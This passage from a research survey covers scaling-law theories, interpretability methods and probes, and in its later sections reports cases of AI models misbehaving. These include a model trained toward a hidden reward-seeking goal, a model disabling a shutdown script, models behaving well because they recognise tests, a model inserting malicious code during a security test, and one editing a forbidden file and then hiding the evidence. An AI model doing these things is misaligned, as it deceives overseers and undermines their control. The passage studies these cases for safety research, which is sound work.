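L ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

More data therefore helps mainly by letting the model use context from further back. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, they are 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. Transformers trained from scratch on different amounts of each text matched both predictions within the margin of error. Ten times as much data should leave 65% of the removable loss on TinyStories and 72% on WikiText, so the theory also predicts that extra data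 helps more on TinyStories.

The prediction is not fully independent of training, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from models they had trained on the same text. But quite different architectures gave the same value, as did a method that only looks up matching strings in the text, which weakens this objection. The difference in scale is a bigger concern, because the theory's usable distance in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models learn from trillions of tokens and take in contexts of more than 100,000.

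These exponents are also well below those fitted to Hoffmann's models. Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta's theory describes early training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that their own exponent of a third applies later. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, isolate another effect by solving a model that predicts each token from the one before and whose performance is limited only by its width. The solution closely matches experiments on two sets of real text, but the system is much simpler than a language model.

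### When the law can be changed

A fitted curve describes how the loss will fall if developers keep training models in the same way. Knowing why the loss follows that curve could also help them find ways to make it fall faster. The standard example is data pruning, which means discarding less useful training examples. As Cagnetta and colleagues recount, Ben Sorscher and others showed in 2022, in theory and in practice, that choosing the data carefully can make the loss fall faster than a power law.

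Michaud's theory shows how choosing the training data could help. In randomly collected text, most new examples involve common skills the model already has, and only a few involve the next skill it needs. If developers could identify the skills and include just enough examples of each, the number of skills learned would grow in proportion to D instead of D^(1/(a+1)), and the data exponent would rise from 0.25 to 0.34. Ten times as much text would then leave 46% of the removable loss instead of 56%. Hoffmann's formula has no term for which text the model is trained on, so this prediction could not have been derived from it.

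The explanations differ on which changes would improve scaling. In Michaud's theory, pruning improves the exponent but the loss still follows a power law, so Sorscher's faster decline must have another cause. Liu and Gore expect changes to the data mixture to shift only the coefficients, and recommend looking for efficiency gains there. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), a study of particle physics models, found that the diversity of the pretraining data and its similarity to the later task shift the exponents themselves. These models are very different from language models, but interventions like this can distinguish between the theories.

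### Predicting an exponent in advance

People who are satisfied with fitted laws and people who want a derivation can accept the same test: calculating an exponent before anyone has measured it. The first group would get a forecast without training a series of smaller models, and the second would get a derivation that measurement could prove wrong. Simon and colleagues judge that no theory can yet reliably calculate exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings, though they cite Cagnetta's work as progress.

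The test could start with several very different kinds of text, such as computer code, legal documents and children's stories. Researchers would measure γ and β for each and publish the predicted exponents. Others would then train models on amounts of text spanning a hundredfold range, large enough to reach the later stage of training where Liu and Gore expect their law to hold. Cagnetta's theory predicts that the exponent will differ between kinds of text, while Liu and Gore's predicts that it will stay near a third. With an exponent of 0.141, a hundred times as much data leaves 52% of the removable loss, and with an exponent of a third it leaves 22%. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on how to estimate the irreducible loss, because a mistake there could produce a difference of that size by itself.

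## Whether knowing the mechanism helps predict and control behaviour

Predicting a scaling exponent before anyone measures it would be good evidence for a theory of training. Mechanistic interpretability can be tested in a similar way. Someone who knows how a model works should be able to predict what it will do on untried inputs, or change its behaviour in ways that other people can't. Several teams tested this in 2025 and 2026, and in those years the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both changed their plans.

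### Three views of what to aim for

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, an approach researchers now call ambitious interpretability. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved to pragmatic interpretability, which uses partial understanding to solve defined problems. The team chooses a goal that matters for the safety of much more capable AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. It then looks for a "proxy task", something it can measure on today's models that would show progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt.

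On this view, understanding still matters, provided that it yields a prediction that could fail. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, deleting that direction should make the model comply. The team regrets spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because nobody knew how accurate they had to be, or for what purpose. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score well but miss any deception that mattered.

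In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends the older aim of fully understanding models, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A real debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. A fix that works for unknown reasons is like a program repaired by switching settings until it stopped crashing, and nobody can say when it will break again. A reader of the essay adds that training a model against a signal from its internals also trains it to evade detection by that signal, and thinks full understanding might withstand this better.

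Researchers can already test Gao's first reason by seeing whether people with internal tools find out more than people without them. The second is harder to test because it concerns models that do not exist yet.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejects the aim of mechanistic interpretability altogether in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). He regards a large model as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracking molecules. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte, so the explanation has to leave out nearly everything. Hendrycks expects it to leave out unusual cases in particular, which are often the dangerous ones.

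Hendrycks also cites earlier results. A 2020 study found that a popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave much the same picture after researchers randomised layers of the network. In 2023, DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla responsible for one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks prefers to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, and has used it to make models more honest and harder to manipulate.

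The kilobyte argument shows that nobody will hold a whole model in mind, but not that a short explanation of one behaviour is useless. Knowing why a drug works is useful to a doctor, for example. The Chinchilla result is a problem for Gao, though, because an explanation that fails when the format changes is unlikely to hold for a different model. *The Misguided Quest* is closer to Google DeepMind's position than its title suggests, since both recommend finding a direction in the activations and using it without first explaining how the network computes it.

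### Reading a concept from the activations

The best-measured comparison concerns probes, which read a property off a network's activations, such as harmful intent in a user's request. Google DeepMind's team expected sparse autoencoders to improve them. The autoencoders' features are supposed to correspond to concepts, so a probe built on a few of them should rely on the right concept and keep working on unfamiliar inputs, where an ordinary probe might fail because it had learned a coincidental pattern in its training examples.

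Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, and took its activations at the last token. To build the autoencoder probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a weighted sum of them. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

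When many methods are tried on many tasks, some will look good by luck. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each task, then scored that choice on separate test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, autoencoder probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average score. Including them also brought no improvement when there were as few as two training examples, or when the mix of "yes" and "no" examples was lopsided. When up to half of the training examples had wrong labels, autoencoder probes did no better than the simplest standard method in a direct comparison.

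The out-of-distribution test used eight tasks with 300 altered examples each. In one, the probe learned to spot the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the researchers then changed the language. The simple weighted sum on raw activations generally did better than the autoencoder probe, partly because the autoencoder's features were not as clean as hoped. Among the eight most useful features for the living-room task, one stood for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that an AI model judged most relevant raised the score by 0.024 on that task and by 0.052 on a task about logical implication. The probe seemed to need all eight features for a third task, recognising politicians.

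In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers describe being "initially tricked" repeatedly by gains that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise found that autoencoder probes for harmful intent did worse than simple ones on unfamiliar requests, and in March 2025 the team cut back its work on autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports slightly more favourable results from testing whether a model's activations show that a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best single autoencoder features were right about 80% of the time and simple probes 90%. On one unfamiliar data set a few features matched the probes, and on another both did badly.

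These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders when the concept is already known, but not against looking inside the network, because the simple probe that did better also reads the activations. Simple probes can also fail. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies inputs that combine familiar concepts in a new way, in networks whose concepts are in superposition. Suppose three concepts are arrows 120 degrees apart on a plane, and a probe for concept 1 is trained on inputs that contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3. Only one straight line separates the two groups, and it runs along the arrow for concept 2. If a new input contains concepts 1 and 3, and concept 3 is stronger, the point falls on the wrong side of the line. The probe then classifies concept 1 as absent, even though it made no errors in training.

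Autoencoders fail on the same toy problem, even when researchers give them the right answers in training. Sparse coding succeeds because it runs a new search on each input for the few arrows that add up to it. When 1 and 3 are present, only one pair of arrows adds up to the input, so the search finds it. This is evidence that knowing how a network stores concepts can help on new combinations, but it comes from an artificial example in which sparse coding could recover the concepts. Nobody knows the list of concepts in a real language model.

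### Looking for a hidden goal

Researchers can use a probe to find only concepts they have named beforehand, but developers also worry about goals they have not thought of. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic designed a game around finding such a goal. They used made-up documents to teach a language model that the automatic graders used in training reward certain things, such as recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained the model to produce what the graders would supposedly reward, even when users would not want it. Four teams investigated the model without being told its goal.

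Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and cleverly chosen prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. Outside testing can therefore miss a goal that other evidence reveals. But it is unclear how much of the difference came from the activations, because the successful teams also had the training data. That data contained the made-up documents, and an ordinary search through it by meaning was a strong competitor to the autoencoder.

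Autoencoders seem better at finding things researchers weren't looking for. In a project supervised by Google DeepMind, researchers came across features that were active on people and places the model had facts about. Adjusting these features made the model invent answers where it would normally respond that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know when the question was easy. The researchers could not have trained a probe for this beforehand, because they hadn't known to look for it.

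In other cases, researchers could predict and control behaviour without examining the network's internals. Google DeepMind's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of maths problems in a computer environment that contained a shutdown script, and warned it that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the script, even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning that such a model writes out before it acts, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour could be mistaken for self-preservation. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The explanation correctly predicted the effect of an intervention, as Woodward's account requires.

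### A behaviour nobody forecast

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so the bad code alone did not cause it.

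Before publishing, Betley's group sent other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are weaker evidence than probability forecasts, but they rule out the common objection that everyone already expected the results. A fitted curve could hardly have predicted them, since nobody had a series of earlier measurements to extend, and no account of circuits had pointed to them either.

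The internal analysis came afterwards, in June 2025, when Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after the extra training. The most important feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced the misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. They reported that its activity could be used to predict whether a retrained model would misbehave. Roughly, the explanation is that the model already had a representation of such characters from its first training, and the insecure code made it more active everywhere. This accounts for the spread to unrelated topics, and it fits the finding that insecure code requested for a security class did not cause misalignment.

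The explanation has also helped somewhat in controlling behaviour. Google DeepMind describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang in which every training example contains a misleading cue that the developer cannot remove. They found the directions in the activations that represented unwanted concepts and deleted them during the extra training, so that the model could not learn through them. This prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data. Preventing the behaviour tests the explanation better than accounting for the original result does, because the researchers had to intervene before the behaviour appeared, though they already knew which behaviour to expect.

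Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Yet training on a few thousand examples of bad code can apparently change a model's behaviour across contexts. A good theory of how models generalise from training should explain both results. Lindsey gives the need to anticipate such effects as one reason for the team's work. Over the past year, the team has shifted from seeking a complete account of networks towards research that could help safety within about 18 months.

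### Models that recognise a test

The strongest practical case for internal tools comes from models that behave well because they are under test. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team dealt with this using a steering vector. One runs the model on two prompts that differ in whether they suggest a test, and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

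v = h(test) − h(ordinary).

Researchers compute a vector v from a single pair of prompts and subtract it from the model's activations h on later inputs, giving h − cv, where c sets the strength. This makes the model less inclined to treat its situation as a test. With this subtraction, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector.

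The eight per cent figure does not measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Changing activations can disturb the model in other ways, and some of the extra bad behaviour may come from that disturbance and not from any change in the model's awareness of the test. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it more likely to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the team looked for. The figure would mean very little if a team chose its vector because it brought out the most bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) offers some preliminary help with choosing a vector. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report there that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Here, knowing a feature's connections as well as its direction improves the prediction.

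The problem has grown since. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from UK AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The two numbers measure different things, since Anthropic's investigators read the activations in each transcript and a judge counted only the transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to a particular choice. Neither number measures how much worse the model would have behaved without that awareness, or whether it would have behaved worse at all, and cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating this.

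In a worst case, a model might misbehave 8% of the time when it takes a situation as real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only about 0.3% of their trials (0.04 × 8%), and a run of 300 trials would have more than a one-in-three chance of showing none. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic allows in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, and also considers the possibility that models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

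Asking a model directly is not a reliable way to predict its behaviour. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into real people's software during a UK AISI security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

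Newer models behaved better in the replay, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may notice that they are being tested. Behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right, but steering the models to suppress their awareness of the test could, if the steering changes nothing else. If the newer models still refrained from attacking, better training would explain the improvement.

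Reading what models write is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. The simple method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown worked because the model wrote down its confusion.

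Anthropic has had some success with the alternative. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that gave itself permission to edit a file it should not have touched, then removed the evidence and called the removal tidying. The removal looked harmless from the outside, but a tool that translates activations into sentences described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. A fluent sentence about activations can still be wrong, just as automatic feature descriptions can look accurate for a network with random weights. This one is convincing mainly because the researchers could also see what the model had done to the file.

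### Forecasts with and without the internals

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that no amount of internal knowledge will yield good forecasts, because an advanced AI acting in the world is computationally irreducible. This means that nothing predicts its behaviour faster than running it. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position a million years from now without working through the years between, but an ecologist cannot do the same for a forest. Coarse predictions are still possible, according to the essay, such as the forest's rough mix of species.

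A commenter on the essay argues that coarse predictions are the ones that matter. Nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, an investigator might find a computation that checks whether the model is still in a test environment, change its result and watch the behaviour change. The case of Sonnet 4.5 was fairly close to this. Running the system is also a poor way to predict rare or catastrophic failures, so ARC wants to calculate their probabilities from the weights.

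A contest between forecasters is needed to settle the dispute. The closest so far is a test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in which tools for reading activations gave AI agents no advantage in predicting a model's response to an edited prompt. That result favours the sceptics, but the agents had already seen the model's answer to the original prompt, and that transcript may contain most of what they needed. The tools should help more on inputs that look nothing like the transcript.

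In a better contest, the organisers would freeze one model and write several hundred questions about what it will do on new inputs. Some questions would involve inputs close to familiar ones, while others would cover long tasks with tools, unusual languages, or the effect of extra training on a narrow set of examples, as in Betley's experiment. Every group of forecasters would get the same time and computing budget, the training data, and permission to run the model on anything except the inputs in the questions. This would remove the double advantage in Marks's game. One group would get nothing more, a second could also use probes and steering vectors, and a third could use those along with features, circuits and any other tools from ambitious interpretability.

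Each forecast would be a probability, which the organisers could score by its squared distance from what happened (1 if the behaviour occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Suppose the behaviour occurs on a tenth of the questions. A forecaster who always answers 10% scores 0.09 on average, while one who answers 60% where it does occur and 4% where it doesn't scores about 0.017. If the gap between two groups' scores varies by about 0.1 from question to question, 400 questions are enough to detect an average gap of 0.01.

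On Hendrycks's view, the second group should beat the first, and the third should do no better than the second. On Gao's view, the third group's lead should grow as the questions move away from familiar inputs. Google DeepMind's team would want to know which tool produced the lead, and would drop the others. The organisers should take the true answers from ordinary use where they can, since a model that recognises that it is being tested could make all the forecasters wrong in the same direction. They could then repeat the exercise on the developer's next model, letting each group keep only its notes from the first. A probe has to be retrained for a new network, but knowledge of a mechanism might carry over. Nobody has yet been able to test that part of Gao's case.

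## Whether the approaches are rivals or work at different levels

Gao and Hendrycks disagree about what internal tools can do to help forecast a model's behaviour. Other disputes in the field may not be real disagreements. Simon and colleagues hold that researchers can study a neural network as physicists, biologists or psychologists would, and will probably need to do all three. In their analogy, learning mechanics is the physics, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is the psychology. Biology lies between the other two and connects them.

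### How well the comparison fits

In discussing how circuits form, Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. This comparison fits better than one with physics and biology. Animals consist of cells and cells of molecules, so whatever physicists learn about molecules holds inside every animal, whereas a circuit consists of weights and activations, not of the training steps that produced it. An anatomist can use physics to work out how much weight a bone will bear, and evolution to explain why whales have hip bones. Learning mechanics would mainly give the second kind of explanation, of how a circuit formed.

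The comparison with physics is also loose because a network's complexity comes partly from its training data. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes "knowledge-out" emergence, in which new properties arise from simple and similar components, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which the system has a complex structure or complex inputs. Tyre pressure is an example of knowledge-out emergence. A language model also has simple components, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which a theory of only the components and the learning rule does not describe.

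Simon and colleagues also say that their three sciences correspond roughly to Marr's levels. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) illustrate the levels with Marr's example of a cash register. The computational level concerns the problem the machine solves. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the items come in, and expectations like this identify the problem as addition. The algorithmic level covers the steps, such as adding digit by digit and carrying, and the implementation level covers the cogs or transistors that perform them.

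Researchers disagree about where their work belongs in this scheme. Ku and colleagues put circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, and study algorithms through behaviour, for example by looking at which errors a model makes. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" because someone always has to argue for where one level ends and the next begins. The abridged online version, *three levels for large language model cognition*, puts circuits at the algorithmic level, reserves the implementation level for details such as chips and rounding errors, and tentatively places scaling laws at the computational level.

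Learning mechanics fits Marr's levels least well, because Marr was describing systems that already work. Simon and colleagues pair it with the implementation level, but it describes how weights change during training, not how hardware carries out a finished network's computation. Angelou leaves open whether training and use need separate sets of levels.

### Four axes, and three studies of in-context learning

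*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* replaces the single ladder with four axes. These are, roughly, how large a part of the system an explanation covers (level of organisation), what kind of reasoning supports it (mode of analysis), which stretch of time it describes (temporal scope) and how widely it should hold (scope of generalisation). The paper uses them to map research on grokking and on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, given "sea → mer, sky → ciel, bread →", a model can continue with "pain".

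Anthropic's researchers traced part of this ability to induction heads. If a text mentions "Dr. Hilty" and later reaches "Dr." again, an induction head can copy the name from the earlier mention. A newsletter guide by Levinstein explains that one attention head cannot do this alone, because the token "Hilty" at first carries information only about itself. An earlier head must add the information that "Hilty" followed "Dr.".

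Two more recent studies approach in-context learning differently. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave language models long strings of letters from random processes and searched the activations for a running estimate of each process's hidden state. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) follows a transformer as it trains on modular arithmetic. The model's epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove, drops sharply around the time it starts to generalise. The studies compare roughly as follows on the four axes.

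| Axis | Induction heads | Hidden-state estimates | Uncertainty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of organisation | Two attention heads | Directions in a layer's activations | The whole network |
| Mode of analysis | Taking a circuit apart and intervening on it | Deriving a pattern from theory, then measuring and intervening | Bayesian statistics |
| Temporal scope | A finished model reading one text | A finished model reading one text | The course of training |
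| Scope of generalisation | Small and larger transformers | Six language models, 40 artificial processes | A transformer trained on modular arithmetic |

The findings on induction heads and hidden-state estimates could conflict, since both concern what a trained model does with its prompt, but the uncertainty study cannot easily conflict with either because it covers a different period.

### Predictions that crossed from one approach to another

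The claim that the approaches are complementary is more convincing if one of them has led to a correct prediction in another. The best example comes from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of what an ideal predictor must keep track of.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated their training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through sees only the digits and has to work out the machine's place in the cycle. The observer's belief state is the probability to give each place. If η lists these probabilities, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the chances of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, then seeing x changes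 the belief to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

An observer who sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit comes next, since no other place in the cycle fits. One who sees 1 and then 0 cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer who saw 01 also knows that a 0 will follow it. A network that treated the two cases as the same would predict the next token equally well but the one after it less well. So a network trained only to predict the next token should still distinguish them.

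If a process has three hidden states, every belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Anyone who knows the process can calculate all the possible points before training a network. For a process called Mess3, these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle. The mapped activations formed the same fractal.

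A fitted map can itself create the structure it appears to find in a network, as Sutter and colleagues showed, so the controls matter. Here the map was linear, and it reproduced the fractal on the 80% of the data held out of the fit. The fractal emerged gradually over training. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

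In Mess3, the next-token probabilities show the same pattern as the beliefs, so that experiment can't show which one the network represents. A second process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. There, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This result appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

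Computational mechanics belongs at Marr's computational level because it concerns what the best solution requires, and here it correctly predicted a measurement inside the network. It does not cover gradient descent. It also does not require the beliefs to appear in linear form, since a hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without beliefs in that form. A theory of training would still have to explain why trained networks arrive at the linear version.

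Shai and colleagues tested only processes with three to five hidden states and had not checked whether the network used its beliefs. Balcells and colleagues went further on both counts. They wrote each process's output as the letters F, Q and V and gave 20,000 tokens of it to models with up to 9 billion weights. They had invented 30 of the 40 processes, so these are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. A linear map recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing the correct belief state into the activations left the predictions about as good as before, while writing in an unrelated one made them much worse. The results were weaker for the smallest model, which on some processes predicted no better than a table that uses only the previous token. All the data were artificial. Nobody can calculate the true belief states for ordinary text, and Shai and colleagues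 expect them to have more dimensions than the residual stream can hold.

Interpretability has also helped learning theory. Interpretability researchers found induction heads by taking models apart, and Simon and colleagues credit the discovery with prompting theorists, among them Bietti, Reddy and Nichani, to study how these heads form during training. *Patterning*, the Timaeus study, used singular learning theory to calculate which text would make the heads form earlier, and retraining confirmed the prediction. That is stronger evidence for a theory than deriving a fact that was already known.

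Researchers can also predict behaviour from the training objective without examining the model's internal mechanisms. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where how common the answer is should not matter. OpenAI's GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29.

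Trott's *How a model got its weights* connects behaviour, mechanism and training in one study of how models tell apart the meanings of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Some attention heads in a small model began to attend to the word that distinguishes them ("marinated" or "friendly") at the same point in training at which the model began to separate the meanings. Disabling those heads did no harm early in training but hurt performance later. It never removed the ability completely, and it removed the least in larger models, where several heads seem to do the same job.

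### Reasons for doubt

These links are all short, and most are in small networks or on artificial data. Nobody seems to have traced a complicated behaviour of a large model, such as emergent misalignment, to the model's circuits and from there to the equations of training. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) gives a reason to expect this to be difficult. People usually discover an emergent property by observing the whole system, and cannot immediately trace it to the components. Without a good description of what a model does, researchers will not know what to look for inside it, much as someone could study organic chemistry without any biology but would hardly know where to start.

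Williams and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, as a firing neuron contains ion channels that open and close, and that no level is more real than the others. On this view, behaviour is evidence about mechanisms rather than an alternative to them. This is a good answer to anyone who insists on a single correct level, but it doesn't show that a particular pair of levels will connect. Researchers have to establish that case by case.

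*Quick Paper Review* contains a blunter objection to learning mechanics, the programme that Simon and colleagues propose. The reviewer complains that most of the work so far re-derives facts that experimenters already knew, and that engineers who build language models say the academic theory has been of no use to them. The reviewer makes an exception for the rules for scaling hyperparameters, but adds that one could find these by experiment or with a toy model. Simon has said that companies used the rules widely, so the two sides are reporting different conversations with engineers. The point about toy models is weak, because although Yang and colleagues did explain their rule with a tiny linear network, such a simple derivation is desirable in a theory. The reviewer has a stronger case in saying that learning mechanics offers no hope of identifying the algorithm inside any particular network.

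A reader replied that the failure of sophisticated theory to extend to the leading models is evidence that the missing complexity lies in the data. The reviewer answered that the random-label experiment had already shown this in 2016, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful.

An explanation can also be correct without changing anything. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI models from three leading conferences. They found that 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a study with users. They also surveyed 34 people who had used such methods. Of these, 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter had either not tested whether it was faithful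 to the model or assumed that it was.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations rarely influence real work. In their survey, however, about three-quarters of respondents said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately, though people who cannot check an explanation are not the best judges of whether it helped. The criticism does not cover research whose main aim is scientific understanding, so it applies more strongly to anyone who promises a tool for developers or regulators than to someone working out how a transformer does addition.

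### Which disagreements remain

Two explanations compete only if they concern the same behaviour of the same system over the same period. This test resolves several disputes. The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found describes how a finished network adds, and the theorem of Morwani and colleagues concerns why training favours single frequencies, so both can be right. Hendrycks's point that meteorologists do not track molecules is a good reason not to forecast a model's average score from its circuits, but it does not count against using circuits to explain why a model wrote "83" after "47 + 36 =". Whether a scaling law explains anything also depends on the question.

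Other disputes remain even when the question is stated carefully. Liu and Gore expect the data exponent to stay near a third for any kind of text, while Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to vary. Méloux and colleagues counted rival explanations of the same network performing the same task. People who agree that every approach answers a proper question can still disagree about which one deserves funding and researchers.

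Researchers have not settled whether induction heads and hidden-state estimates are rival explanations of in-context learning or parts of one mechanism. The largest model that Balcells and colleagues tested typically predicted about as well as a table that uses the last three to five tokens. Induction heads that match several tokens at once could perhaps do that by looking up earlier passages, without estimating a hidden state. But the activations do contain such an estimate, and changing it changes the predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) offers a possible link, in which attention builds up the estimate by moving information around the triangle of beliefs. Researchers could look for the heads that write the estimate into a large model's activations and disable them. If these were the induction heads, the two accounts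 would describe one mechanism. If disabling the induction heads left both the estimate and the predictions intact, the induction-head account would be wrong for this task.
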